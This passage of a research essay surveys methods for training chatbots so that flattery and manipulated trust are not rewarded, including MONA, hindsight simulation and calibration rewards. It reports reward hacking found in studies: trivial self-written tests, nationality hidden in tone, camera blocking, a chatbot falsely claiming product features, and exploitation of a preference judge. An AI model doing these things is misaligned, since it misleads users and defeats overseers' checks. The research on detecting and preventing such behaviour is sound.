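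Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next learner instead of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. For a chatbot, the company would give each user a randomly chosen version at every turn. Half of each version's users in turn 2 would then have been flattered, and both versions would average 0.88 in that turn.

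Context swapping did not work well in the researchers' simulation of news recommendation, which the path-specific experiments later reused. There, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weak model could miss it.

### What a short horizon prevents and hides

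Carroll and colleagues describe three effects of the horizon. A system can't learn influence that takes more steps than its horizon, because it never completes it in training. A short horizon also leaves too little time for some influence to become worthwhile. For example, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is worthwhile only from the third step, so a myopic recommender doesn't do it. But a short horizon also hides any harm that shows up later.

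Their example of the drawback is a recommender that can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first, but it disillusions the user, who then trusts the recommendations less and engages less. A myopic recommender shows clickbait to anyone who still trusts it, while one with a longer horizon shows news. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason.

The same can happen with quick flattery. Suppose users see through the flattering reply before turn 2 and then check every answer. They rate the second turn 0.6, which gives flattery a total of 1.50, compared with 1.60 for the warm reply. An objective that counts both turns now favours the warm reply, but a myopic one still favours flattery, because flattery scores 0.9 on the first turn and the warm reply scores 0.8.

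Lengthening the horizon until such downsides appear may make other kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a recommender with a horizon long enough to avoid clickbait might learn to make users addicted. They also construct a case in which influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile with two to five, optimal with six to 15, and not worthwhile with 16 or more. A developer who tested only horizons of five and 20 steps would wrongly conclude that the incentive didn't exist.

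A fixed horizon also changes the best policy in the clickbait example, which is now to show news until the last step and then switch to clickbait, because no later reward depends on the user's trust. A chatbot trained on whole sessions could likewise gain by flattering the user in its final reply.

Like initial reward, a short horizon gives the assistant no reason to correct a user who already trusts it too much.

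### Letting an overseer look ahead

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Its leader, Sebastian Farquhar, also led the work on path-specific objectives. The method keeps the short horizon and adds a person or model, the *overseer*, who judges in advance whether an action is likely to be useful later. In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a with the highest

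r(s, a) + expected sum of later rewards,

whereas MONA looks for the action with the highest

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The assistant is not rewarded for what happens in later steps. It can still learn a plan with several stages, such as a series of lessons, but only if the overseer can see why each stage is useful.

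Farquhar and colleagues designed the method against *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designer wouldn't want. They call a hack *multi-step* if it needs at least two actions that earn the full reward only in combination. They analyse which variables can affect the score and prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval. They name sycophancy as a *single-step* hack that MONA can't prevent, because one flattering reply can earn a high rating by itself.

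They tested the method in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary training. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had two steps each:

- **Writing code.** The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was scored on whether it passed them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced tests that were trivially easy to pass, and programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA earned a lower score in training but produced better programs.
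- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the new text. In this invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision 100% of the time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality by describing the same finances in a more positive or negative tone. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

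The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected this, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two blocks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms the result with the released data and reports a hacking rate of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0.0% for MONA with a perfect overseer.

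None of these experiments involves a user's trust. The loan setting comes closest, because the tone of one message changes a later decision, but the same model both writes the message and makes the decision. The experiments show that MONA can stop a system from setting up a later reward for itself, but not that an overseer can recognise manipulation of a person.

### Forecasts that bring the problem back

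The overseer must not base the approval on what happens after the action. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by giving the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and scoring its decision. The model being trained again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to simulate turn 2 and use the user's rating as approval. Flattery would then get 0.9 + 0.96 = 1.86, the same total that made it win originally. Farquhar and colleagues raise the same objection to ratings given after the rater has seen a simulated outcome.

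The authors list several ways to produce the approval, from safest to riskiest. In the safest, the overseer approves only actions that would help them finish the task themselves. The authors expect that it will often be better for the overseer to estimate how useful an action would be if the system continued the task, without seeing what the system does next. An overseer could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders in the loan example might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, which would raise the approval.

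A market that predicted user ratings would reward flattery, because flattered users give higher ratings. The developer therefore has to ask the overseer how much a reply will help the user, not how satisfied the user will be.

In the three-reply case, an accurate overseer could compare each first reply's real turn-2 value with the plain reply's 0.50. The warm reply is worth 0.20 more and flattery 0.08 less, so suppose the overseer gives approvals of 0, +0.2 and −0.1:

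| First reply | Turn-1 rating | Accurate approval | Score | Score if flattery charms the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Warm and informative | 0.8 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With accurate approval, the warm reply scores highest, and training at β = 20 from equal shares produces it 98% of the time. If flattery charms the overseer into giving it +0.2 as well, with nothing else changed, flattery scores highest again, and the same training produces it 88% of the time. The shorter horizon removes the reward for later trust, but the overseer has to tell benign rapport from manipulative cultivation.

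The overseer's scores don't need to be exact, but the warm reply wins only if it scores more than 0.1 above the flattering one. If several overseers score each reply and some are charmed while the rest are accurate, flattery wins only when more than two-thirds are charmed. An outside overseer may also be harder to charm than the user, because the praise is about someone else's kitchen. But training will favour whatever kind of praise the overseers don't recognise as flattery.

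### When a model stands in for the overseer

Training needs far more approvals than people can give, so developers would usually train a model to predict them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* tried this on the grid. The best learned overseer prevented all hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under a perfect overseer. The paper attributes the gap to weak optimisation in small pilot runs, so longer training might narrow it, but until then an assistant trained this way could be safe mainly because it is seldom useful.

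A learned judge can also make the opposite error and reward bad replies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write replies in clinical counselling, using rewards from a preference model based on clinical psychologists' choices. Like an overseer's approval, these rewards served as an outside expert's opinion of each reply, though nobody had asked the psychologists for a forecast.

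In the main experiment, the objective was myopic because the policy wrote only one reply to an existing conversation, but the policy still exploited the judge. The reward rose throughout training, while quality on MindEval, a test with simulated patients scored from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

The researchers then tried training on longer conversations. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and each reply received credit according to the average score of all the replies. Much as before, MindEval scores rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. The longer conversations gave the preference model more evidence, including the policy's repetition, but did not correct its mistaken preferences. They also gave early replies credit for later scores, which is the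 incentive that a myopic objective is meant to remove.

The remedy that worked was a list of penalties that changed during training. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 recent replies, looked for bad habits that the preference model seemed to reward, and proposed at most one new penalty. A second model checked each reply against the current list. The reward became

preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

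With these penalties, the model trained on single replies peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. In the longer conversations, its scores stayed high instead of falling.

Two of the 13 penalties from the longer conversations concern flattery. One covers "unearned reassurance and praise", such as calling a patient's idea clever when the patient has only agreed to something minor. The other covers inflated praise of a patient's insight. The list from single replies has no penalty so directly about praise, though it penalises telling patients they have made progress before they have said so themselves. One run of each kind is too little evidence to conclude that the longer conversations caused the praise.

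Reducing unearned praise did not seem to damage rapport. In the single-reply experiment, the final score for therapeutic relationship was 3.79 with penalties and 3.51 without. But Baldo and colleagues used language models as both patients and judges, and they didn't measure trust. Some penalties also come close to forbidding ordinary courtesy, such as one for replies that open by thanking the patient for being honest before asking a question.

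In the three-reply case, a penalty of 0.5 for empty praise lowers the flattering reply's turn-1 score from 0.9 to 0.4, so the warm reply scores highest at 0.8. If the checking model misclassifies the warm reply's friendly tone as empty praise, the same penalty lowers that reply's score to 0.3, and the plain reply scores highest at 0.6.

To correct the preference model, the researchers trained a new one on the original 30,000 or so comparisons plus about 15,000 aimed at the habits they had found. Accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the policy learned to exploit the new model through mostly different habits. A developer who finds that a learned overseer rewards flattery should therefore expect to correct the overseer repeatedly during training.

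### The cost for help that takes several sessions

A good tutor sometimes withholds an answer so that the pupil can work it out. The pupil may dislike this now but benefit a month later. A purely myopic objective includes the dislike but not the later benefit, so any reward for withholding the answer has to come from the overseer's approval.

A small change to the kitchen example shows how much weight approval may need. Suppose users find the advice about what to check tedious and rate the warm reply 0.5. Accurate approval raises its score to 0.7, above the plain reply's 0.6 but below flattery's 0.8. For the warm reply to win, the developer would have to give approval more than 1.33 times its original weight. If the flattering reply charmed the overseer into approving of it as much as the warm one, no weight would be enough.

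If the overseer judges actions well, a short horizon need not limit what the assistant can do. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the total reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. If the approval is instead based on the best possible policy, the agent learns an optimal policy. For tutoring, the overseer would have to predict how much a pupil would learn if an expert took over after each possible reply. An experienced teacher might do this well for fractions, but few people could do it for a year of therapy.

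The assistant also can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have disapproved. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because their main concern is future systems whose plans are too complex for people to check, and in 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. Flattery is a simpler problem, since people can understand it and may still reward it.

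A compromise is to count the rewards of the next few steps and add the overseer's approval in place of later rewards. On the grid, an agent with a less accurate overseer needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but too long a horizon brought the hacking back. A tutoring company could count a whole lesson as one step, so that the tutor could give a hard exercise early and earn credit when the pupil solves it. But the tutor could also earn credit within the lesson for winning the pupil's trust with praise. In the kitchen example, counting both turns restores flattery's lead of 0.26, so approval would have to favour the warm reply by more than that.

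Therapy works partly through trust, so an overseer can't disapprove of every reply that increases it. They need to judge whether the patient trusts the assistant for good reasons, which one session may not show. Reassurance that helps an anxious patient in the first week may have become a way of avoiding the problem by the tenth, and an overseer who reads only the current turn would approve it both times.

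The assistant could explain to the overseer how each reply fits into a longer plan. Farquhar and colleagues allow this, but warn that it can make single-step hacking more likely, because the overseer may approve a bad reply if the explanation is persuasive.

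## Asking for judgement after the outcome or on reflection

MONA depends on an overseer who can predict whether a reply will help. A developer can avoid needing that prediction by waiting until the advice has had some effect before asking for a rating. This helps most where users overrate an answer when they first read it. In the three-reply case, for example, users immediately give the top rating to any answer they followed, even an uncertain one.

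Proposals of this kind ask for one of three judgements, which are easy to confuse because all of them come after the conversation. Suppose the assistant has told the user how many tiles to buy:

| Signal | What the developer asks | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Later rating | "How do you rate last week's advice now?" | Only time |
| Hindsight feedback | "You turned out to be 12 tiles short. How do you rate the advice?" | A real or simulated outcome |
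| Reflective approval | "Here is how the advice turned out, what else you could have done, and how the assistant won your confidence. Do you approve?" | The outcome, the alternatives, the means of influence and time to think |

A user can give a later rating without having learned anything new, and can give hindsight feedback without knowing that the assistant would have praised whatever plan they proposed.

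### Rating the same advice two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that collects later ratings. When someone talks to a chatbot about a topic such as travel or homework, BITE shows them a short questionnaire. It shows another when they later open a related email, such as a booking confirmation, and displays the original exchange as a reminder.

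Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust rating changed for 40 conversations and fell in 32 of them. The p-value was 0.045, which is weak evidence because the researchers tested five qualities and had only eight raters. Interviews suggest some reasons for the changes. For example, one participant had relied on ChatGPT to describe a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, until one of them explained that the policy no longer applied.

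Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't tell whether the second ratings were more accurate or came from hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that one should have known. A related email also doesn't prove that the user followed the advice. The questionnaires may have affected participants, since one said answering them repeatedly made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her. BITE only collects ratings, and the researchers did not train a model on them.

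Ratings from the end of a conversation are a poor substitute for later judgement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots already in public use, found that users often gave a thumbs up as they were leaving, when flattery and pleasantries are common. Users also tended to reward the final answer rather than early clarifying questions, so a model that predicted thumbs up favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. The developers decided against using these predictions directly as a reward.

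### How hindsight simulation works

Real outcomes take time, and it would be wrong to give people bad advice just to collect their reactions. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore simulate the outcome. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their shopping example it has four steps:

1. **Advice.** A customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see the full specifications, but the customer can't.
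2. **Decision.** The customer buys one of the three or leaves.
3. **Simulated outcome.** A language model acting as a *world model* works out what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K.
4. **Rating.** Knowing this, the customer says whether they prefer this shop's chatbot or another shop's.

The developer then trains on these comparisons as in ordinary RLHF, which would have asked for the rating straight after the advice and decision.

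To see why this helps, let s stand for the facts, such as each television's resolution, and z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the benefit the customer can expect if the facts are s and they act on z. Liang and colleagues compare two averages of it:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

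Here b is the customer's belief about the facts, and P is the world model's estimate from its own information, w. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing z, because z determines which facts the customer expects.

Suppose the chatbot assures the customer that the cheapest television has 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who is 95% sure that it does expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the chance is 10% under the world model, the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80.

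This works only if the world model's input doesn't include the chatbot's assurance. If it did, the world model's probability might also rise to 95%, and the false claim would again get a reward of 0.90. The developer can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model will still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't increase its reward by causing them.

The customer's state of mind, z, still affects the hindsight value, because a persuaded customer makes different purchases. Hindsight feedback therefore leaves the assistant an incentive to influence users, which MONA removes. The assistant gains by changing what users do, provided they end up better off, so the warm reply can earn credit for teaching users which answers to check.

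The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If a step is a day and γ is 0.99, a 30-day simulation can miss up to 73% of the largest possible difference, and a one-year simulation less than 3%. A month is enough to judge a television but not a change of career.

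### Shops, restaurants and courses

The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small and now old. The researchers used the larger Llama-3.1-70B to simulate the customers and as the world model. For each setting they collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 of them for training, and they tested on 1,200 further examples.

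They measured true utility separately from satisfaction. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. In online training, the chatbot keeps writing new replies for a reward model to score, while in offline training it learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

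| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Online, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Online, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Online, hindsight from a smaller world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Offline, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Offline, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were very satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Hindsight feedback made average utility positive, even when the chatbot's own small model served as the world model. For restaurants and courses, where the researchers used Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

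These figures come from *partial hindsight*, in which customers find out about the product they bought but not about the others. This leaves room for deception by omission. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained on partial hindsight called a $950 model the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. After buying it, the customer would have found that the racks adjusted and been content, with a utility of 0.81. *Oracle hindsight*, which reveals everything, removes this possibility, but outside a simulation people seldom learn what they would have got by choosing differently.

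The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. A return counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
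|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so their immediate ratings would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer the honest one. The immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but no correlation was detectable for the other chatbot. The study took participants about five minutes, so it can't show what happens once people have come to like an assistant.

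Training on shopping alone also affected other tasks. On TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, average accuracy on hallucination questions was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight. On a measure of how far answers shift to suit the user's stated preferences, where lower is better, the scores were 0.685 for the original model, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight. Training on hindsight therefore made the chatbot more truthful but only slightly less sycophantic, which is understandable because the simulated shopping penalised false claims about products but included no test of praise.

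### Whether users find out

In the three-reply case, suppose users rate the second turn once they know what each answer was worth to them. The ratings then equal the real values, which are 0.50 after the plain reply, 0.70 after the warm one and 0.42 after flattery. If the model starts out giving each reply equally often, training at β = 20 makes it give the warm reply, which is the right one, 98% of the time, and no one has to recognise flattery for this to happen.

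This assumes that users notice bad results. Suppose they discover only a fraction n of the unsure answers that let them down, and rate the other unsure answers they follow 0.9, the same as sure ones. Flattery's rating becomes 0.87 − 0.45n and the warm reply's becomes 0.75 − 0.05n, so flattery is rated higher if n is below 0.3. Users soon notice when they have too few tiles, but they may not hear about a breach of the building rules until they sell the house. The Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and whose ratings stayed above average, may not have noticed bad results either.

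### When the advice has changed the judge

In Liang and colleagues' equations, the conversation can change what users believe but not what they want. A user who buys a disappointing television learns that they were wrong about it, but an outcome can't correct a user's standards in the same way. Suppose someone talks to a companion chatbot every evening and gradually stops seeing friends. After six months they know how things turned out, but they may still approve because they have come to prefer the chatbot's company.

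The condition that Kanwal and Tran call *reflective endorsement* has this weakness when it stands alone. It requires that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where τ is everything that happened up to time T and θ_T is what the user wants at the end. D measures how strongly the user, looking back, would prefer a readily available alternative, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the developer will accept. An assistant can meet the condition by giving the user a better history or by changing θ_T until the user approves of the one they got. Final reward fails for the same reason.

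Kanwal and Tran pair endorsement with their other limits. They also suggest that a developer could require endorsement over a period instead of on one date, which would rule out endorsement that comes from a passing mood but not from a lasting attachment.

In the three-reply case, suppose flattery makes users so fond of the assistant that they add 0.4 to their later rating, even though they know how the renovation went. Flattery then scores 0.82, above the warm reply's 0.70, and training at β = 20 produces flattery 92% of the time. If the warm reply also gets a goodwill bonus, flattery scores higher only when its own bonus is more than 0.28 larger.

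A developer needs a way to remove from ratings the goodwill that would have arisen however bad the advice was. Discounting every rating from users who have grown fond of the assistant would go too far, because their approval may be well founded, as it may be when patients grow fond of a good therapist. In this example, removing more than 30% of the goodwill from flattery is enough to put the warm reply ahead.

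**A panel that has never used the assistant** has no such goodwill and would score flattery at 0.42. Panelists should see what the user wanted and what happened, but preferably not the conversation, because reading it might win them over too. But they may misjudge what matters to this user. For example, they might disapprove of the evenings with the companion chatbot without knowing that the user had just lost a spouse. Real users would also have to let strangers read about their lives.

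The assistant cannot influence **goals that the user wrote down beforehand**, provided the developer collects them before the first conversation. Someone can later check whether the kitchen came in on budget and passed inspection. But holding users to their first goals can lock them into those goals, as initial reward does, and vague goals give little protection. The companion chatbot could meet the goal "feel less lonely" even if it had steered the user into relying on it.

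**Disclosing the methods** comes closest to testing for benign rapport. The developer could tell users that the assistant praised 95% of the plans it saw, including those that failed, and then ask for the rating. The rating should fall less if the assistant's warmth came with real help than if it gave praise that anyone would have received. But knowing more may not undo the influence. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice swayed people just as much when they believed it came from an AI. The assistant in training must not write the disclosure, because training would then reward disclosures that keep users fond of it.

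**A break before rating** is the easiest repair. It lets moods pass and results arrive, and the drop in trust that BITE recorded is at least consistent with a benefit. But an attached user may miss the assistant during the break and return more grateful. A developer could measure how much a break helps by randomly choosing which users take one.

For a kitchen planner, it is probably best to have a panel score progress towards goals set in advance, with disclosure to a sample of users as a check. For a companion chatbot, the panel and the user may disagree about what a good life looks like, and the developer has to decide whose view counts. Measuring the disagreement is still useful, because if users and panel agree about newcomers but disagree more the longer people use the assistant, goodwill may be inflating the users' ratings.

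### A mode for long-term well-being

*Position*, which Ashton Anderson and three colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that providers should offer at least one widely available mode optimised for long-term well-being. Providers would also keep the ordinary assistant, because immediate preferences are a reasonable guide for tasks like coding and summarising. People who opt in would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks along with them, or a coach who challenges them. They could also agree to answer questions days or weeks later about things like regret and progress towards their goals. Providers would use the answers for evaluation at first, and for training once researchers had validated them.

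In the paper's example, a user keeps asking about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. Telling the user once that the other person is probably just busy is harmless. Repeated over several weeks, the same reassurance can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, and no rating of a single reply would penalise it.

The main technical obstacle is *credit assignment*, working out which replies caused a result that arrives much later. Suppose users' outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 1 for reasons unrelated to the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.28 between the warm reply and flattery, a developer needs about 200 users for each. If the reply is one of hundreds and its effect is a tenth as large, the developer needs about 20,000 users for each.

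*Position* suggests three kinds of training signal. The least demanding scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as supporting someone without endorsing their interpretation of events. Researchers would still have to show that these scores predict outcomes that matter. The most demanding compares whole interaction histories and ranks them higher if they end with less regret. This avoids having to work out how much each reply contributed, but users who never realise that the assistant misled them will not report regretting it.

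A *value model*, which predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, falls between these options in the resources it needs. In the three-reply case, the model would start at 0.54, the average of the three real values. The warm reply raises the prediction to 0.70 and flattery lowers it to 0.42, so training can credit them with +0.16 and −0.12 straight away. As the paper acknowledges, this solves credit assignment but doesn't specify the right outcome. If the model predicts later ratings that include the 0.4 of goodwill, flattery gets +0.15 and the warm reply only +0.03.

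In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) built a value model for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of them work. Their long-term outcome was whether users came back within a set number of days. The model also predicted more immediate behaviour, such as whether the user would agree with the assistant, gain an insight or complain.

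In simulated conversations, Zhu and colleagues chose among four candidate replies using different combinations of these predictions. Choosing by predicted return alone raised retention by only 0.78 percentage points, because one reply hardly changes the chance that someone comes back. A mix of 26 signals raised it by 1.54 points, and choosing only the replies that users were most likely to agree with raised it by 1.47. With this last method, users agreed more, had fewer insights and wrote shorter messages. They also expressed less distress, which the researchers attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

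A developer who rewards a delayed outcome can therefore still end up rewarding replies that please users. The 95% figure is rough because the researchers trust their simulation to rank the options but not to measure the gaps between them. They did not test the agreement-only version on real users because they considered it unsafe.

The researchers trained a chatbot on the mix and compared it with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned after a week was 2.60 percentage points higher with the new chatbot. Its users also showed more insight and positive emotion, and they agreed with the chatbot more often. The trial did not measure symptoms of depression or whether users' trust was deserved. The researchers point out that people have to return to benefit, and that heavier users of Ash tend to improve more. But people may keep using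 a chatbot because they are already improving.

### Who decides what is good for the user

Critics can call a well-being mode paternalistic, because somebody has to define well-being and the assistant will then push users towards it. *Position* replies that users choose the mode, see any pushback briefly explained in terms of their own goals, and can overrule the assistant or switch back. It concedes that defaults, labels and interface design could still steer people, and recommends that providers audit these as well. An assistant trained on immediate approval also steers people, towards whatever pleases them now.

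This reply is convincing for someone who asks a coach to help them finish a thesis. It is less convincing for an attached user, who may leave the mode as soon as it challenges the attachment. If the provider prevented them from leaving, the charge of paternalism would be justified. An opt-in mode can therefore protect people who want protection, but the provider still has to fix the ordinary assistant's objective for everyone else.

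Another objection is that follow-up questions intrude on users' privacy and produce sparse, biased answers. *Position* accepts that measurement is difficult and asks providers to collect as little data as possible, with consent. It adds that providers already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects.

Bias in who answers the follow-up could be the harder problem for trust. Suppose half of the users in the mode are attached to the assistant, and 60% of the attached users answer but only 20% of the others do. Attached users then supply three-quarters of the answers, and training mostly reflects their approval. So the provider should ask people at sign-up for permission to contact them even if they leave, and put the most effort into reaching those who have left.

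## Rewarding reliance that matches how reliable the assistant is

Later ratings depend on who answers the follow-up and how attached they have become to the assistant. A developer can look at what users do instead. If the developer knows how often the assistant is right on each kind of question, and records which answers users follow and which they check, they can score the assistant by how closely users' reliance matches its accuracy. The aim is for users to follow the assistant where it is likely to be right, whether that means more reliance or less.

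### When following is better than checking

The usual definition of appropriate reliance judges one answer at a time, so following a wrong answer counts as *over-reliance* and rejecting a right one as *under-reliance*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a version that starts from the user's first judgement. A user who starts out right but switches to the AI's wrong answer has over-relied on the AI, and a user who starts out wrong but ignores the AI's right answer has relied too much on themselves. If the user and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI.

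Guo and colleagues point out that treating the acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance can produce contradictions. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more often. Yet most of the loss in the same experiments comes from people accepting wrong advice, so by the usual definition they rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues instead compare how often people follow the AI with how often a perfectly rational person with the same information would. Following it more often is over-reliance, and following it less often is under-reliance. A rational person sometimes follows advice that turns out to be wrong, and this doesn't count as a mistake.

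For a chatbot user, the rational choice depends on a threshold. Let q be the probability that an answer is right. Suppose a right answer is worth V, acting on a wrong one costs L, and checking always finds the right answer at a cost of c. Then

value of following = qV − (1 − q)L

value of checking = V − c,

and following is better when

q > 1 − c / (V + L).

The numbers in the three-reply case fit V = 1, L = 1 and c = 0.4. Sure answers are then right 95% of the time and unsure ones 45% of the time, and the user should follow any answer more than 80% likely to be right. If the penalty for a wrong answer (L) were 3, that threshold would rise to 90%. If instead the penalty for checking (c) were 0.6, the threshold would fall to 70%.

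The assistant could also apply the threshold itself, by declining to answer when it is too uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining when q is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 4 gives the kitchen user's threshold of 80%, so an assistant trained with it would ideally decline exactly the questions that the user ought to check.

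Since errors matter more to some users than to others, He and colleagues trained a single model to read the required accuracy, p, from the prompt. They based the penalty for a wrong answer on p/(1 − p). An earlier attempt had failed because of the training algorithm, which compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by the spread. If a group of answers contains only two different rewards, this division erases the difference between a large penalty and a small one. They removed the division and scaled down the largest rewards as training went on. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of declined questions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to adjust to p, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy and believed they were getting it would still have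 relied on it too much.

### Confidence that users can act on

An assistant that states how confident it is lets each user set their own threshold for relying on an answer. Its confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Users are calibrated if they follow answers above their threshold and check the others. A developer needs both, because accurate percentages don't help a user who ignores them.

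*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in the models' answers generally matched the models' real accuracy less well than the models' own internal confidence did. The gap narrowed but didn't close when the researchers worded each explanation to fit the model's confidence. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines a text as calibrated if it enables its reader to make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

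Confidence can be calibrated and still not help a user decide which answers to check. The kitchen assistant is right 70% of the time overall, so if it says "70% sure" about every answer, it is perfectly calibrated. But a user who checks any answer below 80% would then check everything and get 0.60. If the assistant says 95% for the sure answers and 45% for the unsure ones, the same user gets 0.75. The second assistant's confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones, a property called *discrimination*. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of weak discrimination in which using a well-calibrated confidence score to cut a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its correct answers.

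To train a model to state its confidence honestly, a developer can use a *proper scoring rule*, under which the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule. It penalises the model by

(stated confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model says 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it says 90% or 50%, the expected penalty is 0.25. A penalty on the plain distance, without the square, would not be proper. Saying 70% would then cost 0.42 on average and claiming certainty only 0.30, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

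Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this score with the usual reward for right answers. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)².

A model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier score alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other proper rules can still favor deliberately wrong answers even when the reward for right answers is included. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 20% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence would earn −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

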